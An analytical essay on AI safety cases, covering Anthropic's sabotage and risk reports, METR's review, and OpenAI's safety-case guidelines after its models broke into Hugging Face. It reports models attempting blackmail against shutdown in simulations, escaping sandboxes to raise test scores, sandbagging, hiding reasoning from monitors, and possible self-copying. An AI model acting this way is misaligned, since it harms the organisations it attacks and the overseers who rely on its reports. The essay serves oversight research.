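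Admitting a weakness is better evidence of a company's intentions, depending on the weakness. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Any company could admit that without losing anything. It also disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have underestimated the danger. That admission is riskier, especially for a company that doesn't intend to fix the problem, because critics can check the next report for a fix and a plaintiff can quote the admission in court.

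A critical outside review passes the test most clearly, as long as the company can't control its contents. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic was slow to commit to such reviews because a reviewer with access to secret material has great credibility, and the company can't easily argue back in public without revealing the secrets. That risk gives a company good reason to be nervous, but it also makes the review informative. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that reviewed the pilot, access much like that of its own risk staff. These employees may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. In November, in a separate project, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was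 awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down and which was about to sell shares to the public. But redactions kept METR from giving more detailed figures, so Anthropic still had some control over what was published.

When a company raises its own estimate of the risk, that is better evidence of concern for safety if new safeguards or a delay follow. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, and it turned on filters that still annoy biologists. A company that cared only about sales would have avoided that conclusion. If a higher rating brings no new safeguards and no delay, the company gives up much less, and the rating may even work as advertising, because it suggests that the model is powerful. The State of AI similarly argues that Anthropic's general warnings helped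 to set the company apart from its rivals. It gives more weight to the warnings in the prospectus, because the company can be liable for what it tells investors.

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy therefore affects the company's credibility in two ways. Under the old rules, a statement that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have been very believable, because the company would have given up so much by making it, while a statement that the model was still below the threshold deserved some suspicion. Under the new rules, the company has less reason to play down a risk, but it also gives up less by admitting one, so outsiders learn less from the admission about how seriously the company takes the risk.

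### Reasons to stay silent

Karnofsky points out that the staff who care most about safety often do much of the work a safety policy requires, and may have to neglect more important projects to do it. Anthropic found in 2024 that testing its models every three months led to rushed work, and it switched to testing every six months.

Publishing can also give away secrets. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to remove text to protect its intellectual property, other people's privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. Some removals are plainly justified, since a detailed account of how a company detects misuse would help people evade detection. But an argument is hard to judge without its most important evidence, and the company decides what to remove.

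Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and new regulation for all of them. That gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want other companies to be careful, and publishing its own reports is one of the few ways it can put pressure on them. But publishing also gives critics something to quote, and readers could easily conclude that the more open company has the more dangerous models. A company that publishes nothing may attract less attention.

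### Who publishes

The pressure has worked better on some companies than on others. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to early June. The table shows the grades for the six Western companies in the three areas closest to safety reporting.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
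|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The grades reflect the panel's opinions and cover more than safety reports. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey, which xAI and Mistral did not do. But the top three scored far above the rest. OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic on risk assessment before rounding because it ran a broader set of tests and used more outside testers, so the company that publishes the fullest arguments doesn't necessarily do the most testing. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its release decisions in the structured way that Anthropic's risk reports do. OpenAI has since turned to safety cases, after an incident in July.

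Chinese developers publish far less, even by a much lower standard than a safety case. According to The Indian Express, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and for only nine at or before launch. SemiAnalysis counted only results from a specific test of a named model, not general statements that a company had tested for safety. The companies may have run other tests in private.

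The figure could exaggerate the difference from the West. It covers every release since 2021, probably including many small models that nobody would expect to be dangerous, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Its other finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

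SemiAnalysis says that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess the risks of their most capable models. A company that expects no such duty has no reason to practise for it. Market pressure doesn't seem to be making developers publish either. If customers treated silence as a bad sign, every company with decent test results would want to publish them, and soon only those with the worst results would stay silent. Of the 857 releases, 813 carried no safety disclosure, so Chinese developers evidently don't expect silence to hurt them much.

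## How the argument in a pilot report is built

A report's length is weak evidence of care, so readers deciding whether to trust it have to follow its argument. In the pilot, Anthropic makes three general claims about Claude Opus 4 and uses them to examine nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. Its 2026 reports cover much the same dangers, but Anthropic had to rebuild the argument because newer models had become too capable for parts of the old one to hold.

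### What the pilot covers

The pilot covers only what Anthropic calls sabotage risk, the risk that the model itself takes harmful actions its developer didn't intend and that these contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It doesn't cover a terrorist using the model to design a weapon, or more ordinary faults such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

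Each of the nine pathways ends in an intermediate event that could lead to mass deaths, rather than in the deaths themselves. For example, Opus 4 might tamper with an experiment so that a bad safeguard appears to work, and Anthropic might then rely on that safeguard to contain a far more capable model. Anthropic expects nearly all of the catastrophic risk in scope to pass through an event like this. It's also much easier to argue about whether a model could ruin an experiment than whether it could cause a disaster years later.

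Most of the analysis covers the use of Opus 4 inside Anthropic. Anthropic's staff give new models wide access before almost anyone else does, and the company has computing power that would be useful to a rogue model. Other AI developers and governments get one pathway each. Ordinary customers get very little attention, although they can connect Claude to whatever systems they like without telling Anthropic. The company admits that it is less able to measure the risks from customers' use, but says this wasn't a major reason for giving them a low priority.

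### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gives three reasons to worry less that Opus 4 will deliberately cause harm. It claims that the model is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. It also claims that on complex tasks the model can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when asked to, and that the model is unlikely to have dangerous goals that last from one interaction to the next.

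For each claim, Anthropic also asks whether the model could have faked the evidence. Engineers testing a footbridge can skip this step because a bridge can't change its behavior to pass a test.

The evidence of unreliability came from published test results and informal testing by staff. Opus 4 made clear mistakes on long tasks even in software engineering, where Anthropic had tried hardest to get good work from it. It occasionally got two- and three-digit sums wrong, called software functions that didn't exist, and tried to take payments into accounts it had made up. A model that makes such mistakes would probably fail to carry out a long secret plan.

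Opus 4's unreliability could in theory have been sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely, partly because it had trained the model hard to be reliable, and partly because staff give an unreliable model less access, which would hinder most schemes the model might have. Better evidence comes from earlier Claude models, which were also unreliable and improved gradually. If Opus 4 was only pretending, Claude models must have jumped from real incompetence to being both competent and good at faking incompetence.

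To find out whether Opus 4 could hide what it was doing, Anthropic ran three tests:

- In SHADE-Arena, the model gets an innocent main task and a harmful side task, and has to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it never managed to avoid mentioning the side task.
- In a research test, it had to do machine-learning work badly on purpose without a weaker model catching it. Its attempts were generally either obvious sabotage or adequate research.
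- In a test of strategy, it had to commit sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did extremely poorly under the conditions most like real use, though it was somewhat competent when it could easily tell which cases nobody would check.

Failing such tests doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because better prompting might have drawn out more skill. Anthropic isn't highly confident that it saw the model's best effort on any of them. It is more confident that the model wasn't failing deliberately. All three tests monitored the model's written reasoning in some form, so the model would have had to recognise the test and decide to incriminate itself without writing any of this down. However, Anthropic's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning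 was weaker evidence than it might seem.

Most of the evidence about goals came from an audit before release, which included well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of people probing the model. In extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. In others, it sent mass emails to journalists and police about apparent crimes by its users. But it nearly always acted openly, and Anthropic found no dangerous aim that carried over from one setting to another. So the claim is only that Opus 4 probably wasn't working steadily towards a hidden end, though it might behave very badly in a rare and strange situation.

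A model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers had earlier trained models to have hidden flaws and then checked whether the audit methods could find them. The methods worked in both exercises, which is encouraging, but two exercises are limited evidence. Anthropic also points out that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, behaved in public use much as it had in testing. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behave well only in tests, some difference should have appeared after release. A model might still be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, but Anthropic thought this would require implausibly good awareness of its situation.

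In one automated part of the audit, Opus 4's writing clearly showed that it suspected a test in about 5 per cent of conversations, and it behaved much the same in those as in the others. Anthropic rightly calls this only slightly reassuring, because the 5 per cent excludes any conversations where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

A check on cheating during training is more convincing. If Opus 4 had been learning to cheat secretly, it would have mentioned cheating less often in its reasoning while still cheating in its code. Anthropic ran its detectors on the reasoning and code comments alone and on the full record, and the rates at which they flagged cheating moved together.

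The argument about goals rests almost entirely on what Opus 4 and similar models did and wrote, because Anthropic made no significant use of tools that read a model's internal activity. The imaginary developer in one of Anthropic's 2024 sketches did make significant use of them.

### Nine pathways

Anthropic judges each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. Many harmful acts in unrelated conversations would require a lasting goal, which Opus 4 didn't seem to have. Difficult steps would require skill and concealment, which it also seemed to lack. The table gives Anthropic's ratings of the available reassurance, and the last column lists Anthropic's other moderate or strong reasons.

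| Pathway | Harmful acts needed | Lack of harmful tendencies | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly doing poor work on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak | Research doesn't depend heavily on AI |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Few, difficult | Moderate | Moderate | |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models | Few, difficult | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary security |
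| Corrupting the training data of later models | Some, moderately difficult | Strong | Moderate | |
| Leaking company secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak | |
| Copying itself to an outside computer | Few, difficult | Moderate | Strong | Limited harm if it succeeds; security; limited ability |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Some, difficult | Moderate | Weak | Limited ability |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate | Limited use there |
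| Distorting government decisions | Many, moderately difficult | Strong | Moderate | Limited use there |

Even patchy monitoring can be useful against a plan that needs many steps, because detecting a handful of clear sabotage attempts would be enough for Anthropic to withdraw the model or watch it much more closely. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of being caught, a model that tried thirty times would escape notice only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a model that needed to try only once.

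Leaks are the hardest pathway to rule out because Opus 4 wouldn't need any skill to post a document it could already read, or a lasting goal to do it once. Anthropic ran a small test in which the model, set up much as staff use it for coding, came across evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. It leaked nothing in any of the 110 runs, ten for each of 11 scenarios. Even if those runs were a fair sample, the true leak rate could be as high as about 2.7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, so Anthropic gives the test only limited weight.

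Anthropic also expects a leak to do much less harm than the other pathways. A leak counts as a catastrophic risk here only because Anthropic assumes that its own success makes an AI catastrophe less likely, so damage to the company makes one more likely. Someone who thinks Anthropic is speeding up a dangerous race wouldn't accept that assumption, though they might have other reasons to worry about its secrets leaking.

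One pathway in the report is the model copying itself elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 never tried to escape on its own initiative, even when escape looked easy. But when a test placed it on an outside computer as though it had already escaped, and gave it new instructions, it was very likely to follow them. It didn't seem to treat running without permission as a problem. Anthropic's argument that this pathway is low-risk therefore depends mostly on how hard it would be to escape unnoticed and how little harm it expects an escaped copy to do.

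The effect of deliberately poor research is easier to bound. People still took part in all the critical work, so Anthropic thought Opus 4 was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard by selectively doing bad work. Anthropic expected human involvement to offer less protection as it handed more of the research to AI.

Anthropic doesn't claim to have considered every severe form of sabotage, but it argues that the same evidence would largely address the others. That is plausible for other long, difficult plans, but less so for harms that need only a single easy act.

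### Why the safeguards need to fail separately

Anthropic bases its conclusion that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible" on the limits of the model's abilities, the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals, and Anthropic's own safeguards. It says the risk could rise substantially if any of these changed much. The three offer less protection together if they would fail for the same reason.

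An invented calculation shows the difference. Say there is a 0.05 probability that a model has harmful tendencies. Testing misses such tendencies with probability 0.2, and monitoring after release misses them with probability 0.1. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the probability that the model is harmful and gets past both is:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

But monitoring only has to deal with the harmful models that testing missed, and these may be unusually hard to catch. If whatever defeats the tests also raises monitoring's miss rate to 0.8, the result is:

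0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008, or eight in a thousand.

The risk is eight times higher, even though the tests are as good as before and monitoring still catches most of the harmful models that would have failed the tests anyway.

In the pilot, a model that could keep its intentions out of its written reasoning might defeat both the audit and the monitoring, because the testers and some of the monitors read that reasoning. Anthropic also used Claude models to run or score parts of the audit and to do some of the monitoring, so a blind spot in those models could affect both. Anthropic says relatively modest monitoring is enough for many pathways because Opus 4 is bad at hiding what it does. Security measures that restrict where data can go are more independent, since they don't require anyone to understand the model's intentions.

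Anthropic gave no numerical estimate, saying that the pathways aren't well enough understood. That seems reasonable, because nobody has measured how strongly failures of testing and monitoring are correlated, and the correlation could change the estimate by a factor of several. But without a number, one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another may take it to mean one in a million.

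### When the argument stops applying

Anthropic wrote the pilot so that it could also cover later models that were similar enough. It left out most evidence from after the release of Opus 4, because a new model wouldn't have any, and it listed developments that would cast doubt on the argument. Anthropic would have to look again if, for example:

- a new model's reasoning improved by about as much as the best models had improved in three months of early 2025;
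- a new method cut the failure rate on any of the concealment tests to less than half that of Opus 4;
- a model went through at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the last model covered;
- fewer than 25 technical staff could see how a model behaved in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applied;
- a model did nearly all the work in some critical area of safety or security research, without experts routinely checking it closely.

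The exact numbers are judgement calls, but they let outsiders catch the company applying an old argument to a new model it doesn't fit. The argument for Opus 4 also covered Claude Opus 4.1 after a lighter audit, because the two models were so similar. Anthropic thought the argument would need at least minor revisions to cover Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, because both were better at recognising tests and Sonnet was also more capable.

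### Google DeepMind's simpler argument

Google DeepMind has published an argument that depends on fewer things. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues reason that a model can't scheme, meaning secretly work against its developer, unless it can get around oversight and understands its own situation. They built five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second, and argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. None of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

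This is an inability argument, like the UK institute's published template for cyber operations. It resembles the pilot's argument reduced to its claims about reliability and concealment. A great advantage is that nobody has to establish the model's goals. It's also easy to see when the argument no longer works, because a new model will start to pass the tests. The developer then needs a different argument. Anthropic's mixture is messier, but if one part fails, some of the argument remains.

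DeepMind's reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, are closer to system cards. For each dangerous capability, DeepMind records whether the model has reached the threshold. Unlike Anthropic in the pilot, it doesn't work through how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and how much reassurance there is at each point.

### How newer models weakened the 2025 claims

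Anthropic's claims about inability also soon became harder to support. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, no longer treats weakness on complex tasks as a separate claim, and uses it only to support the claim that the model couldn't undermine the company's assessment of it. In METR's (2026) summary, Anthropic began with the expectation that models produced by its current training are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. It then argued that its assessment had found no evidence of such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

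The claim about concealment had become narrower. According to the pilot report, Opus 4 couldn't reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks. By February, Anthropic was reporting that Opus 4.6 was "significantly stronger than prior models at subtly completing suspicious side tasks", in a passage that Upstox quotes. A model that hides side tasks well may still be unable to keep up a false character through weeks of varied testing, so the new claim could still be true, but it leaves less room for error.

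In its first Risk Report, published the same month, Anthropic rated the danger from misalignment "very low". In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The update has separate sections on whether the model can reason without revealing its reasoning, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

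By August, Anthropic had dropped the claim that models were unreliable after tens of minutes. Its new Risk Report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, known only as Model 2. Staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic said its most concrete tests of automated AI research no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic therefore can't use those tests to show that a model is weak in this area.

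### The eight claims of August 2026

In August, Anthropic organised its case around kinds of misalignment instead of starting with general facts about one model. Some misalignment is already known, such as bad behaviour that staff have seen. Anthropic divides unknown misalignment into a kind that would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, which it calls pervasive, and a kind that would appear only in particular contexts. A model that tried to weaken monitoring wherever it worked would have pervasive misalignment. If it did so only when working alone with its successor's training data, the misalignment would be context-dependent, and testers could much more easily miss it.

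For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic adds up the results, then separately addresses harm by routes it hasn't listed and misalignment that someone deliberately puts into a model. The table shows how the eight claims fit into this sum and which parts of the pilot they most resemble.

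| Claim in August 2026 | What it supports | Nearest part of the 2025 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Most of the other claims | Opus 4 can't reliably hide what it does |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Harm from known misalignment | Bad behaviour is rare and isolated |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probability of the pervasive kind | No lasting dangerous goals |
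| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Probability and harm of the context-dependent kind | Bad behaviour is rare and isolated |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Share of harm prevented | Ratings for monitoring and security |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Share of harm prevented | No separate argument |
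| 7. The list of threats is good enough | Harm by other routes | Remarks on other pathways |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A separate part of the total | Mostly out of scope |

This arrangement makes gaps easier to find. For example, the LessWrong post notes that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much harm unknown pervasive misalignment would do if it existed. Anthropic relies on such misalignment being very unlikely, and is only moderately hopeful about stopping it. The list of pathways now has eight entries and no longer includes leaks, which Anthropic had been least able to rule out in 2025. There is a case for dropping leaks, since Anthropic had always considered them the pathway furthest from direct catastrophe, but the list does look more reassuring without them.

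For most reversible harms inside the company, the safeguards claim depends on four steps, all of which have to hold. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, that some attempts would happen where monitors could see them, that monitors would probably detect at least one, and that staff would then respond in time. It makes a separate argument for self-copying and for running unmonitored inside the company, where the harm might be irreversible.

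The argument that pervasive misalignment is unlikely still depends heavily on whether its pieces of evidence are independent. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and "unlikely" again based on its alignment assessment of current ones. Its experiments with deliberately misaligned models and the way it trained the current ones each make pervasive misalignment "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines these into "very unlikely", which four independent reasons could well justify. But the evidence from earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have noticed if they had been misaligned, and the assessment of current models makes much the same assumption. Both therefore depend on the claim about covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as a model's ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight.

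Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if that one were false. The eight claims are therefore far from independent layers of protection. The company also says models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the company's further concern that models may understand its monitoring better than it thinks. That would be a real case of the problem in the invented calculation, because one ability would weaken both the tests and the monitoring.

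### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to Mowshowitz, the company says that its claims would imply a very low risk from the pathways it covers, but that it chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain.

SiliconANGLE links the change to recent security incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models were attempting the task they had been given, so the incidents don't show that they had a hidden goal. The incidents count more against the idea that Anthropic would quickly notice dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *An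 alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three cases only when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts, and that this search missed a fourth case from January. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which also affected the argument. Anthropic had concluded from experiments with deliberately misaligned models that severe misalignment was unlikely to arise by accident and would be easy to spot if it did. The LessWrong post says the incident made Anthropic less confident in these conclusions.

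According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR's reviewers later questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Caution may not have been the only reason for the higher rating. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", and Mowshowitz observes that the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. If so, Anthropic couldn't have rated the overall risk below "low" without contradicting its own claims.

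## What the exercise changes inside the company

Writing a safety case could make a model safer because the company has to set out claims that depend on one another. If one is weak, the company has to fix the problem or admit that the conclusion is less certain. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic's pilot, in which an outside reviewer's question exposed a mistake about how the company had trained its own model. OpenAI has since said that no frontier training run should continue without a written argument for its safety. At both companies, though, it's hard to tell which changes would have happened without the writing.

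### How a written claim creates work

A company might claim that its monitoring would catch a model tampering with its successor's training data. The person responsible for that claim might then look for evidence and find that the monitors cover only eight of the ten systems that produce the data. Each team knew about its own system, but nobody had needed to count them all. The company can then extend the monitoring to the other two systems, show that tampering there would do little harm, or weaken the claim.

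In a system card, the same company could accurately report how well its monitors work on the eight systems without mentioning the other two. If it were writing a safety case, it would soon encounter this gap in its monitoring. But weakening the claim takes an afternoon, while extending the monitoring might take a month, so a company in a hurry may make the document more honest without improving the monitoring.

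Anthropic's pilot involved a lot of this searching. According to the summary of a talk by Bowman, the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, and studying models in real use exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

### The correction about written reasoning

Much of the pilot's evidence came from reading Opus 4's written reasoning, which is good evidence only if it shows what actually drives the model's behaviour. A developer can accidentally undermine this evidence by penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, because the model may keep cheating and just stop mentioning it.

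Early in its review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected to rely on. One was that training had never directly penalised the model for writing about scheming, deception or other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of the report.

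In the published version, Anthropic admits that training probably discouraged such revelations and says the company could have made the reasoning less faithful in other, indirect ways. It gave METR further details in private, and later explained publicly in the Haiku 4.5 system card how it had dealt with this kind of pressure in three of its models.

To see why this matters, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that testers read its reasoning and find no sign of one. If a model with such a motive would have revealed it 90 per cent of the time, and an innocent model never looks guilty, the remaining chance of a hidden motive is:

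0.05 × 0.1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.005, or about half a per cent.

If training has taught the model to keep such things to itself, so that it would have revealed the motive only 30 per cent of the time, the remaining chance is:

0.05 × 0.7 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95) ≈ 0.036, or nearly 4 per cent.

The testers saw exactly the same thing in both cases, but in the second they should be about seven times as worried. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Opus 4.)

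The correction weakened two of the pilot's three general claims, the ones about concealment and goals. Anthropic had argued that a motive to deceive would have shown up in the model's writing. METR replied that the concealment claim covered only complex tasks, and that keeping quiet about a bad goal might not be complex. The model might do it by habit because it had learned in training not to put such thoughts into words. The same habit would undermine the claim that Opus 4 had no lasting dangerous goals, because the model could recognise a test and behave well without writing that it had noticed.

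METR also doubted Anthropic's check for secret cheating. METR thought it wasn't obvious how fast mentions of cheating should fall if the model was learning to hide its cheating, and said the pressure on the model's reasoning was a reason to take that possibility more seriously.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had raised little concern. With a more capable model, the same mistake might have changed the conclusion.

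This mistake came to light only after Anthropic had a full draft and someone asked for the evidence behind one particular assumption, so writing the argument down hadn't been enough. METR had also used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, so a company can face such questions without writing anything like a safety case. But the written argument made clear how much depended on the answer and gave Anthropic something specific to correct. The correction is unusually good evidence that the exercise had an effect, because both METR and Anthropic described it.

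### What else Anthropic changed

Bowman and colleagues credit the pilot with two broader changes. Anthropic substantially revised its threat models, which describe how a model might cause harm. It also changed how it trains models so that their written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor.

The training change closely matches the correction. Anthropic says it moved away from this kind of pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and METR had proposed avoiding it where possible. But both models came out before the report, so Anthropic must have made the change while the review was still under way, and it may have had other reasons. Bowman and colleagues say only that the pilot "supported" the changes. Anthropic also said it had no strict policy against such pressure, so it remained free to use it again.

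An appendix to the pilot proposes further research and safeguards that Anthropic could add in the short term. After finishing the main draft on 20 August, Anthropic focused on describing its existing situation more clearly and left new safeguards for later. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had clearly improved the report, but the issue counts don't measure how much it had improved the safeguards.

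Some significant issues from the review were still unresolved when Anthropic published. One was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged what a model would need to do to sabotage safety research or corrupt training data. METR pointed out that this probably depends on the company's precautions, and that current models could conceivably manage it if there were none.

METR also advised Anthropic to work harder to collect and document incidents, because finding nothing worrying means little if nobody has looked very hard. Whatever the company did in response wasn't enough to catch the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests when they happened.

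The pilot was also slow. Anthropic published the report 69 days after the main cutoff for evidence. Bowman and colleagues say they put completeness and clarity ahead of speed, which is reasonable for a trial. But the delay would be a problem if a release had to wait for the report. OpenAI was preparing to replace GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it. At that pace, a company would have to build the argument while developing the model, or release models less often.

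### Review by colleagues

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the pilot, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the review. The team had already examined the evidence that Opus 4 fell below the threshold for a required case. It could read everything Anthropic removed from the public version and saw evidence that wasn't in the report at all. Anthropic asked it to comment on both the argument and the removals.

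Like METR, the internal reviewers endorsed the overall assessment of risk but questioned some of the reasoning and evidence. The pilot team didn't accept every criticism in the two reviews. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish the report and both reviews without waiting.

Colleagues have an advantage as reviewers because they know how the company really works and whom to ask. Anthropic also made the unredacted report available to its technical staff more broadly, so an engineer who knew a sentence was wrong could object. METR asked the company to let employees see its checklist answers too.

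The disadvantage of internal review is that the reviewers work for the company they are criticising, and its managers decide what to do about the criticism. Publishing the review helps a little, because outsiders can then check whether the next report has the same problems.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its plans for safety cases after its models had caused real damage. In July 2026 it was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them from doing harm. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* describes how they got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face,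 a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for data that would improve their score.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and made it public before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the models "rogue", because they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. Her point matters for understanding what went wrong, but a safety case for the test would have needed to claim that the sandbox could hold these models, and that claim would have been false whether or not they were "rogue".

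In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored far more of what its models did. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they receive an alert about a likely breach of an important security boundary and can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

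OpenAI made the changes partly because of the breach and partly because it had concluded on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company described the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards for more capable models.

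### A safety case before each training run

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls those an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover what happens once staff or customers start using a model.

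Each case should explain how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review that follows. Another team member looks for holes in the case and makes a separate estimate of the risk in a written dissent, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the training run.

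The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The company should have a plan to immediately pause every affected run if it discovers something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is true.

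On paper, this deals well with gaps that nobody is responsible for. The guidelines would also address Anthropic's mistake, because they say that the automated graders used in training shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide things there. A team writing a case would have to check this before the training run continued, whereas Anthropic discovered its mistake months after releasing the model.

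The vetoes may be weaker than they sound, because all the named leaders work for a company that wants the run to succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. He thinks full implementation would be a great improvement on current practice, but doubts it would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

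### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access.

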